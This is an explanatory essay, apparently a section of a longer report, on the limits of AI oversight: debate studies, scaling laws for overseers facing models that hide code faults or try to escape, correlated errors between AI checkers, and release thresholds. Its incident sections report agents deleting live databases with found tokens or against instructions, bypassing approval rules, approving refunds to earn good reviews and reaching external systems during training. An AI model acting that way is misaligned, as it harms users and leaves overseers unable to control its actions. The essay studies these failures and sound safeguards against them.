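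Early results from assisted judgment were also encouraging. Bowman and colleagues found that people who could chat with an unreliable AI answered hard questions better than either the AI or people working alone. But *Confirmation bias* reanalysed the data and found that on factual questions, participants were less likely to be right if they exchanged more than one round of messages with the AI. Perhaps many of them relied on their own knowledge when they had it and otherwise accepted what the AI told them. That strategy works only while people know things the AI doesn't, so it should become less useful as models improve.

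*Confirmation bias* then tested people on subjects they knew little about: contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions, and the AI's initial answer was right on three of them. Talking to the AI raised their accuracy from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by accepting its initial answers. Half of the people first read arguments for both possible answers. This made no significant difference overall, although this group did better on the questions the AI had got wrong.

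In the second experiment, 106 freelancers saw GPT-4's answer to each of 48 questions and then spent about 20 minutes per question researching it online. Half of them also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to look up. Their final judgments were 73% accurate, compared with 74% for the other freelancers and 75% for GPT-4's own answers. The researchers paid at least $17.50 per question for these judgments. Both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong.

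Debate has done somewhat better. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested it on claims about COVID-19. Debate raised human judges' accuracy by 6.9%, while *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for one answer, lowered it by 1.3%. AI judges told to imitate people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time with debate, compared with 70.1% for human judges.

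Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent test, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They recruited 507 people for five experiments on ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Judges chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. The table includes some of the AI judges that did the same task.

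| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Individual people | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Groups of people, votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The improvements for people, groups and GPT-5.2 were statistically significant, as was Gemma's decline. Consultancy changed people's results little, from 51.3% to 48.8%.

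People gained less accuracy than the first row suggests. They began below 50%, so tossing a coin instead of using the debate would have improved their accuracy by nearly nine points. Their final score was only nine points above the consultancy group's, and with fewer than 100 people in each group, that gap could easily be due to chance. More confident judges were right more often, however. After a debate, 61.3% of all judgments were correct, compared with 74% of those from judges who were at least 75% confident. An organisation could send the less confident verdicts to somebody else, but it would still act on many mistakes.

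The AI judges had less to gain from debate because most of them already knew the answers. They also heard a stronger model argue for a false statement. After debate, the smallest judge in the table scored at about chance, so a weak checker can do worse with an expert's argument than without one.

In their review of earlier experiments, Carro and colleagues report that debate helps when the debaters can read a text that the judge can't see. Without that advantage, it doesn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. When people over-delegate, the AI often doesn't know the answer either. Debate can bring out what the debaters know, but the judge won't hear that the forecast omits some customers if neither debater has noticed.

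Developers can also use debate to train models, but a limited judge then has to stay reliable while the debaters learn to win. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that extra turns helped a deliberately weakened AI judge, which was most reliable when one debater argued, the other replied and the first responded. Training with the weakened judge and all three turns produced a model nearly as accurate as training with a normal judge and only the first two. Some judges still got worse as training went on, and one became easily swayed by the second debater. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies a version closer to critique, in which the judge hears a critic's argument and then decides whether to reward a single proposed answer.

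### How large a gap can oversight bridge?

All of these methods pair a stronger system with a weaker judge, and a better model widens the gap unless the judge improves too. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how the chance of successful oversight depends on that gap. They had AI models play games in which one side tries to get away with something and an overseer tries to stop it. They scored the players on the Elo scale used in chess, where

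chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's score − overseer's score)/400))

An overseer with the same score as its opponent wins half the time. One 200 points behind wins 24% of the time, and one 400 points behind wins 9%.

Engels and colleagues give each model one score for overseeing and another for evading oversight, both of which depend on the model's general ability. They assume that a model below some level of ability performs very poorly at the task, that its score then rises linearly with ability, and that the score levels off once the model has mastered the task. Oversight gets easier as models improve if the overseer's score rises faster with ability than the opponent's, and harder if it rises more slowly.

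A weak overseer can also work in stages, overseeing a slightly stronger model that then oversees a stronger one. Whether this helps depends on which side the game favours. Suppose both lines are equally steep, and the final model is 400 points stronger than the first overseer in general ability.

| Overseer's advantage against an equally able opponent | One step of 400 points | Two steps of 200 points |
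|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 6% |
| 400 points | 50% | 58% |

Every step has to succeed, so each added step is another chance to fail. In the first row, nothing offsets that risk, but in the second row, the smaller gaps more than make up for it. Recursive oversight therefore works best where checking is already easier than deceiving the checker.

Engels and colleagues used their measurements to estimate the success rate at a general gap of 400 points, with the best number of steps for each game. With a gap that large, people comparing the two models' answers would prefer the stronger model's about ten times out of eleven.

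| Game | What the overseer has to do | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the debater with the true answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault deliberately hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

Debate looks far better than the other three games, but a judge who guessed would be right half the time. The estimates for all four games fall further as the gap grows.

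The trends are more encouraging for debate. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, stronger models were better judges but no better at winning debates, so a judge that improves along with the debaters should do better over time. In Backdoor Code, the models that hid faults improved faster than the models that looked for them. Stronger models more often produced a fault that worked as intended, but the inspectors caught about the same share of working faults whichever model had written them. This is some evidence that stronger models' errors aren't always harder to notice.

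An accountant can't use these figures to estimate how often an AI checker would miss an error in a tax return. In the games, the overseer faces an opponent that is trying to fool it, while most mistakes in delegated work are accidental. Accidental mistakes may be much easier to find, unless training has rewarded the AI for sounding convincing. The hidden faults were often obvious to people, and in the war games another AI decided what happened and whether the escape succeeded. Engels and colleagues measured only single steps of oversight, and calculated the results for several steps by assuming that a failure at one step doesn't affect the next. The study is most useful for showing that the outcome differs between tasks and depends on how fast checkers improve relative to the systems they check.

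### When the checker shares the blind spots

A capable checker is of little use if it makes the same mistakes as the AI it checks. Suppose an AI makes 100 errors and a checker catches 90% of them regardless of type, leaving 10. Now suppose the checker has some of the same weaknesses as the AI and can't detect 50 of the errors. If it catches 90% of the other 50, 55 errors remain in total. The checker might still score 90% on a test that uses randomly chosen errors from other sources.

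*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that AI judges favour models that resemble them. Nine judges marked 39 models' answers to difficult questions without seeing the correct answers. Every judge gave higher marks to models that answered more as it did, even after Goel and colleagues accounted for the models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model and 67% from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, with 51% correct compared with 41%.

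To measure similarity, they start from

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on most questions even if their errors are unrelated, so the formula removes the agreement expected from their accuracy alone. A κ of 0 means that the errors overlap no more than chance would predict, and 1 means that the models agree completely. The full measure also uses the probabilities that models give to each answer.

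The formula leads to a simple result for yes/no questions. Suppose the AI and its checker have the same error rate e, and the checker misses an error whenever it would have made the same one. Then

m = e + κ(1 − e)

The table applies this to invented numbers.

| AI and checker | Error rate of each | κ | Errors the checker misses | Undetected errors per 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older models | 20% | 0.1 | 28% | 5.6 |
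| Newer models, no more alike | 10% | 0.1 | 19% | 1.9 |
| Newer models, more alike | 10% | 0.5 | 55% | 5.5 |

Halving the error rate cuts undetected errors by two thirds if the models don't become more alike. If they do, and κ rises to 0.5, almost all of that benefit disappears.

Goel and colleagues found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks they used. They warn that people may rely more on AI oversight just as its errors become more correlated. Their data don't show whether the rise in similarity is large enough to cancel the fall in errors. The data also come entirely from multiple-choice questions and from models released before 2025's frontier systems. Models' mistakes could be less alike when they write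 long reports or use different tools.

Choosing a checker that differs from the worker should help. In the study by Carro and colleagues, AI judges also discussed debates in panels of seven. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% when the judges were drawn from different models, but lowered it slightly when they were copies of one model. In the panels of copies, judges in the minority gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones, while the mixed panels showed the opposite pattern. The researchers also gave the judges in the mixed panels different personal backgrounds to imitate, so the difference between models may not explain all of the gain.

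Differences between models are also useful in training. Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on answers from weaker ones. The stronger models became more accurate than the weaker ones on average, and gained most where the two had made different errors.

### Proofs and tests

Some checkers don't need to be nearly as capable as the system they check. Lean is a language for writing mathematics so that a computer can verify it. Its proof checker is a small program that applies fixed rules and needs no information about why the proof works or how anyone found it. A stronger AI can write a longer and stranger proof, but the program will still reject any invalid step. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) gives mathematical proofs and formally verified code as examples of work that people can delegate without having to trust the AI. It contrasts these with open-ended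 research, which requires either a highly trusted AI or expensive supervision.

Even with formal checking, people still have to make sure that the AI proved the right thing. Suppose a firm asks for a program that sorts a list and a proof that its output is always in order. A program that always returns an empty list would satisfy that requirement. Somebody has to notice that the requirement doesn't mention keeping the original items. Checking the requirement is usually much less work than checking the whole proof, but it still takes a person who knows what the firm wanted.

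In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, and the company says the results without formal proofs could contain errors. A mathematician can accept a Lean proof after checking that its definitions and statement of the theorem are correct. For the other manuscripts, the mathematician must also follow the argument, which can take substantial work.

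Automated software tests are weaker than proofs because they cover only the cases somebody included. In the Backdoor Code game, a successful entry passed all of a program's original tests but gave the wrong output for an input the AI had chosen. Tests can miss an accidental fault in the same way.

Tests can also reject correct work. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models fix faults in real software. At least 82 of them (59.4%) had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI had selected problems that models often failed, so the share in the whole benchmark is probably lower. But the 138 problems make up 27.6% of the benchmark, so at least 16% of all its problems have flawed tests.

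Flaws that make tests reject correct work don't create undetected errors, but they lead people to repair work that was already right. They also matter more as AI improves. Suppose a set of tests catches every faulty program but also rejects 5% of correct ones. If an AI writes 100 programs and gets half of them right, the tests reject the 50 faulty programs and two or three correct ones. If it gets 95 right, they reject the five faulty programs and about five correct ones. Half of the repair work is then wasted, and somebody has to check the tests to find that out.

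### Releasing only what passes

Most office work has no proof checker, and an AI checker will miss some errors. An organisation can still accept the AI's work when the checker is very confident and send the rest to a person, but it has to decide how confident the checker must be. In *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, Cho and Sun (2026) developed a way to set that threshold using experts' judgments.

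In one set-up, one AI answers a question and a second gives the answer a score from 0 to 1, along with feedback. If the score is too low, the first AI tries again, up to ten times. A release rule sets the minimum score and the maximum number of attempts. Before using any rule, the organisation runs the system on pilot tasks, and experts judge answers that scored high enough. For each rule, a statistical test checks whether the experts found few enough errors to show that the rule's error rate is below the organisation's limit. Of the rules that pass this test, the method picks the one that releases the most work. If no rule passes, experts do all the work.

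The test accounts for the fact that a rule is more likely to look good by luck when many are tried. With the settings Cho and Sun used, the chance of choosing a rule that exceeds the limit is at most 10%. The guarantee covers the error rate among all released answers, so any single answer may still be wrong.

One test of this used 8,495 questions about company financial reports, with an error limit of 5%. Accuracy rose from 53.6% on the first attempt to 88.7% by the tenth, which was still too low to release every answer. Relying on high scores alone didn't work well either. Releasing answers after five scores in a row of at least 0.95 let the AI handle 76.9% of the questions, but 5.7% of the released answers were wrong. Requiring three perfect scores in a row met the limit but released only 1.3% of the answers.

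With 5,000 expert judgments, their method released an average of 24.2% of the answers, and 1.2% of those were wrong. In almost every run it chose the same rule, which released the first answer to receive a perfect score within ten attempts. With only 1,000 judgments, it approved that rule in 3 runs out of 30 and released nothing in the others, so the average share of answers released fell to 2.5%. The rule was no less accurate, but 1,000 judgments were usually too little evidence to approve it.

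Harder questions made this problem worse. Cho and Sun selected 1,676 questions, most of which required at least three calculation steps. The AI answered 32.6% of them correctly on the first attempt and 78.5% on the tenth. A score of 0.90 from the checker was a poor guide to whether an answer was right. Of the answers that reached this score on the first attempt, 13.5% were wrong, as were 24.7% of those that first reached it later. Repeated attempts apparently gave the AI more chances to produce a wrong answer that the checker scored highly.

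A perfect score was much more reliable, with errors in only 1.5% of the answers released within ten attempts. Still, the method approved no rule at the 5% limit in any of 30 runs, even with up to 800 expert judgments. With a 10% limit and 800 judgments, it approved the perfect-score rule in 22 runs and released an average of 10.6% of the answers, none of which were wrong in the final test. Experts therefore still did about nine tenths or more of the work on hard questions.

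Setting up such a system takes a lot of expert time. If judging an answer takes an expert as long as answering the question, the AI saves as much time as 5,000 judgments took only after about 20,700 further questions, since it handles about a quarter of them. If judging takes a quarter as long, about 5,200 questions are enough. Either number of questions could be practical for a bank that answers the same kinds of question every day, but not for a consultant with a new problem each week. The experiment may also make the judgments look easier to obtain than they are. Cho and Sun took most of them from the benchmark's answer key, corrected with help from an AI, and removed 377 questions whose answers they couldn't reliably determine.

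If a new model makes fewer errors on the same tasks, the organisation can approve a rule with far fewer judgments. The number needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the margin between the rule's error rate and the limit. In one simulation, 600 judgments were enough when the margin was five percentage points, but a margin of one point required 16,300.

But the guarantee holds only for the models and the kind of task in the pilot. If an organisation installs a new model, or if its staff respond to good results by sending the system harder questions, the organisation has to collect new judgments before it can rely on the guarantee again.

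## Do the remaining failures do more damage?

An organisation can act on only a few wrong answers and still suffer badly from them. In the cost formula, L is the loss from each undetected error. L can rise while errors become rarer, because people who have seen an AI succeed often let it do more by itself.

Suppose a firm has an AI write routine changes to a database, which an engineer first tries out on a copy. One change in 100 contains an error that nobody notices, and each of those costs $500 to sort out. The firm then buys a better AI, which leaves an undetected error in only one change in 1,000, and lets it work directly on the live database. (These numbers are invented.)

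| | Undetected errors | Loss per error | Expected loss per change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old AI, working on a copy | 1 in 100 | $500 | $5.00 |
| New AI, working on a copy | 1 in 1,000 | $500 | $0.50 |
| New AI, working on the live database | 1 in 1,000 | $10,000 | $10.00 |

Between the first row and the last, the error rate falls tenfold and the loss per error rises twentyfold, so the expected loss doubles. The new model would have cut the expected loss to 50 cents per change without live access, and the firm added $9.50 by granting it. That could still be a good decision if live access saves more than $9.50 of the engineer's time per change. But the firm could easily misjudge it, because there is a 37% chance that nothing goes wrong in the first 1,000 changes.

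As with the longer tasks discussed earlier, a rise in L does no harm if useful work rises just as much. It is dangerous if losses grow faster than the work does, or if a single loss is too large for the firm to survive.

### What changes when an AI acts

A person who gets advice from an AI may notice a mistake before acting on it. An agent that acts by itself removes that step, so people may notice a mistake immediately and still be too late to prevent the damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Among reports of harm or demonstrated attacks, users noticed at once in 83% of the cases that mentioned whether they noticed. Of the cases where recoverability was known, 40% involved some permanent loss, and another 29% took substantial effort to repair. People probably report permanent losses more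 often than ones they fixed in a minute, so the true share of permanent losses is likely to be lower.

Users can't count on the agent to alert them, either. In 68% of the reports that described its reaction, it carried on as if nothing had happened. The agent's access also affects the damage, since 42% of the reports involved harm outside the project it was working on.

A mistake can also spread widely before anyone finds it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a faulty access check written by an agent from Lovable, which sells AI tools for building apps. The check let in the people it should have blocked, and more than 170 apps were released with it.

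Wang and colleagues studied 695 incidents and found the same 12 kinds of failure whether the AI had little autonomy or a lot. But with more autonomy, some failures reached people who had never used the agent, and some were impossible to undo. They argue that what users can see, stop and undo depends on both the model and how an organisation deploys it. The same model can therefore have a low L in one organisation and a high L in another. Mistakes in advice can be expensive too. Deloitte produced a A$440,000 report containing fabricated research and quotes, which nobody caught before publication.

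### Ordinary tasks that went wrong

In April 2026, PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, lost its live database during a routine task. Jacobs reports in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* that the company was using Cursor, a coding agent, with Claude Opus 4.6. The agent ran into mismatched credentials and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, wrongly assuming this would affect only the test environment. According to The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’*, the agent used an access token it had found elsewhere in the system.

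The deletion took nine seconds. The cloud provider, Railway, required no confirmation, the token had no restrictions, and the backups were on the same volume as the data. IBTimes UK's *Startup Says AI Agent Went Rogue, Deleted Database, and Broke Live Systems* reports an outage of more than 30 hours. PocketOS still had a three-month-old backup, and its founder, Jer Crane, spent hours helping customers reconstruct later bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Most of these details come from Crane. Some come from an explanation he got by asking the agent afterward, which isn't reliable evidence of why it acted that way.

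A photographer in Greece had a similar experience in December 2025 while using Google's Antigravity agent to sort files. While clearing one project's cache, the agent deleted an entire drive partition. The command bypassed the recycle bin, and Wang and colleagues report that recovery largely failed. ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, notes that he partly blamed himself for trusting the agent so much.

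In the third case, a Louisiana lawyer used Claude to write a motion to exclude evidence from a personal injury case, and a law clerk found fabricated quotes in the first draft. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that the lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reviewing it. The judge found seven more quotes that were either missing from the rulings cited or misrepresented. He fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course, but still granted part of the motion. The lawyer's mistake therefore did his client little harm, but the judge had to do the checking that the lawyer had skipped.

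Stories about faulty orders and refunds are harder to verify. The Romanian broadcaster Știrile ProTV relays two from CNBC. In one, a drinks maker produced hundreds of thousands of surplus cans because an AI system failed to recognise new holiday labels and kept triggering production. In the other, an AI customer service agent began approving refunds against company policy after such refunds earned it positive reviews. Executives at other companies told these stories without naming the firms involved, and it isn't clear whether either system used a recent model.

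### Mistakes and unauthorised actions

An agent can fail at its task by misjudging what a command will delete, or exceed its authority by deleting something it was told to leave alone, even if it does so flawlessly. The clearest example of exceeding authority is from July 2025, when Replit's coding agent deleted a company founder's live database despite repeated instructions not to make any changes. Both problems occurred at PocketOS, where the agent misjudged what the volume contained and nobody had asked it to delete anything.

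*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), a catalogue of 199 agent incidents, suggests that neither problem is unusual. It lists 25 cases in which an agent acted on the wrong target, such as the wrong path or recipient, and 27 in which an agent went beyond its goal. In another 27, an agent took a high-impact action where a human process would have required a confirmation or a limit.

Better models should choose the wrong target less often. It is less clear that they will stay within their authority, because a more capable agent may also be better at finding a forgotten token or a way around a block. Some agents appear to disobey only because they have lost an instruction. The catalogue describes an assistant built on OpenClaw, an agent program, that was told only to suggest which emails to delete. It lost this instruction when it condensed a long conversation to save space, and then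 deleted more than 200 emails. Zhong and colleagues point out that a better model alone can't fix this, because the instruction is no longer there to follow.

In 2026, AI laboratories also disclosed that some of their agents had accessed external systems during training and testing. These incidents are a reason to worry about containment, but they are weak evidence about competence, because the agents were in artificial settings and were often succeeding at difficult technical work that nobody had authorised. The incidents give little indication of how often an agent would ruin a set of accounts.

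### What can limit the loss?

The PocketOS disaster would have been easy to prevent. A token that worked only in the test environment would have blocked the deletion whatever the agent assumed. Daily backups stored elsewhere would have limited the loss to about a day of data. Crane put more blame on the systems around the model than on the model's decisions.

Firms can also make actions reversible. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes in a staging area until the user accepts them. It shows the agent what each command has changed and lets it restore an earlier state. In 11 test tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes looked consistent with the goal, but the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as without YoloFS (99%) and interrupted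 the user less. YoloFS can therefore lower both the cost of checking and L, though users may well approve a harmful change that looked reasonable to the agent.

In the database example, suppose staging lets the firm undo nine errors out of ten for $500 each, while the tenth still costs $10,000. The average loss per error falls to $1,450, and the expected loss per change falls from $10 to $1.45, well below the $5 the firm was losing with the old AI. People who think the remaining failures will do more damage must therefore explain why firms would extend an agent's access without taking precautions like these.

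One reason is that some actions can't be undone, such as leaking a password or sending an email that a customer has already read. Another is that agents can inherit permissions that let them bypass rules. Wang and colleagues describe an Amazon agent, Kiro, that had an engineer's elevated permissions and so bypassed the requirement for two people to approve changes to live systems. Kiro took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

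Insurance can keep one failure from bankrupting a firm, but it reduces the total damage only if insurers require precautions. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) considers how a scheme based on recorded promises could have applied to nine reported incidents. In the Replit case, the scheme could have identified the deletion as a violation if the provider had classed the database tool as destructive and recorded its use. But an approval for a general computer command doesn't show which files the command will delete. The exercise is hypothetical, so it doesn't show that insurance would have prevented any of the losses.

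Liability gives people a reason to be careful by making them pay for the damage they cause. This could help with the mismatch Huang and colleagues identified, where a worker delegates too readily because the institution bears most of the loss. But the penalties in court are fairly weak. Langham (2026) counts 1,192 American cases of AI errors in filings from the start of 2025 to late July 2026, and 155 of them (13%) led to monetary sanctions. The errors also burden the courts, and in Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, a federal judge in one of the country's busiest divisions complains that the court has "scant resources to spare" for finding fake citations.

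### Counting failures without counting tasks

Fabricated court citations are probably the best-counted failures of delegated work. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about filings with AI-generated errors. It had reached 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Langham's figures for the United States are 11 cases in 2023, 37 in 2024, 524 in 2025 and 668 in roughly the first seven months of 2026.

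This growth doesn't show that AI became worse at citing cases. If twice as many people use AI for their filings and each filing is half as likely to contain an error, the count stays the same. Use has grown. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates at law firms said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Judges and opposing lawyers have probably also become more alert to fake citations, which would raise the count.

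More recently, the worldwide count has fallen from 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, Robert reports. The fourth quarter had 117 cases when it was a little more than half over. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools. If use kept growing, errors per AI-assisted filing must have fallen even faster than the count, which supports the optimistic view.

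But the database contains only errors that a court noticed and mentioned. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) adds that most decisions come from state trial courts and are hard to find online. Errors may also be getting subtler. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes a federal appeals court that observed in February that the problem now often takes the form of false quotes or misstatements of law. Looking up a citation is enough to catch an invented case, but catching a misdescribed one requires reading it, so a shift toward misdescribed cases would lower the count even if the number of errors stayed the same.

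Rates would be more useful than counts, but the available ones measure different things. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* (2026), from Clio, which sells legal software, counts about 955 documented cases among roughly 40 million filed in American courts since January 2023, or one in 42,000. The denominator includes cases in which nobody used AI. If people used AI in 5% (an invented figure) of the 40 million cases, the rate would be about one in 2,100. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* measured the models directly and found a hallucination rate of 6.57% for GPT-5.1, significantly worse than before. That is the error rate before anyone checks the output, and OpenAI has since replaced the model.

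The evidence on agents is weaker. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) covers 487 records. Among those in which a generative AI system had acted, actual harm occurred in 8% of the records for agents that needed approval and 54% of those for fully autonomous ones. Kumar and colleagues warn against treating this difference as strong evidence that autonomy is dangerous. Many records describe weaknesses that researchers demonstrated without hurting anyone, and the share of such records differs between the groups. Only two of the records for approval-based agents came from failures or attacks in actual use, compared with 33 for fully autonomous agents. The registry also doesn't record how many tasks either kind of agent completed safely.

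Even the cause of a failure can be disputed. After a series of outages at Amazon in March 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that internal documents had originally listed AI-assisted changes as a factor. Amazon said only one of the incidents involved AI, and that the cause was a user error whose effects its systems failed to contain.

To find out whether real deployments resemble the last row of the database example, researchers would need records from the same firms before and after they adopted a better model. The records would have to show how many tasks the firms delegated, what access the AI had, how many errors got through, and how much damage each error did, including those that somebody fixed in a minute. Researchers would also need the same figures for people, since engineers sometimes delete live databases too. Cloud providers could supply some of this data by publishing how many destructive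 commands agents run and how often customers then ask to have their data restored. A brief search found no published figures of this kind.
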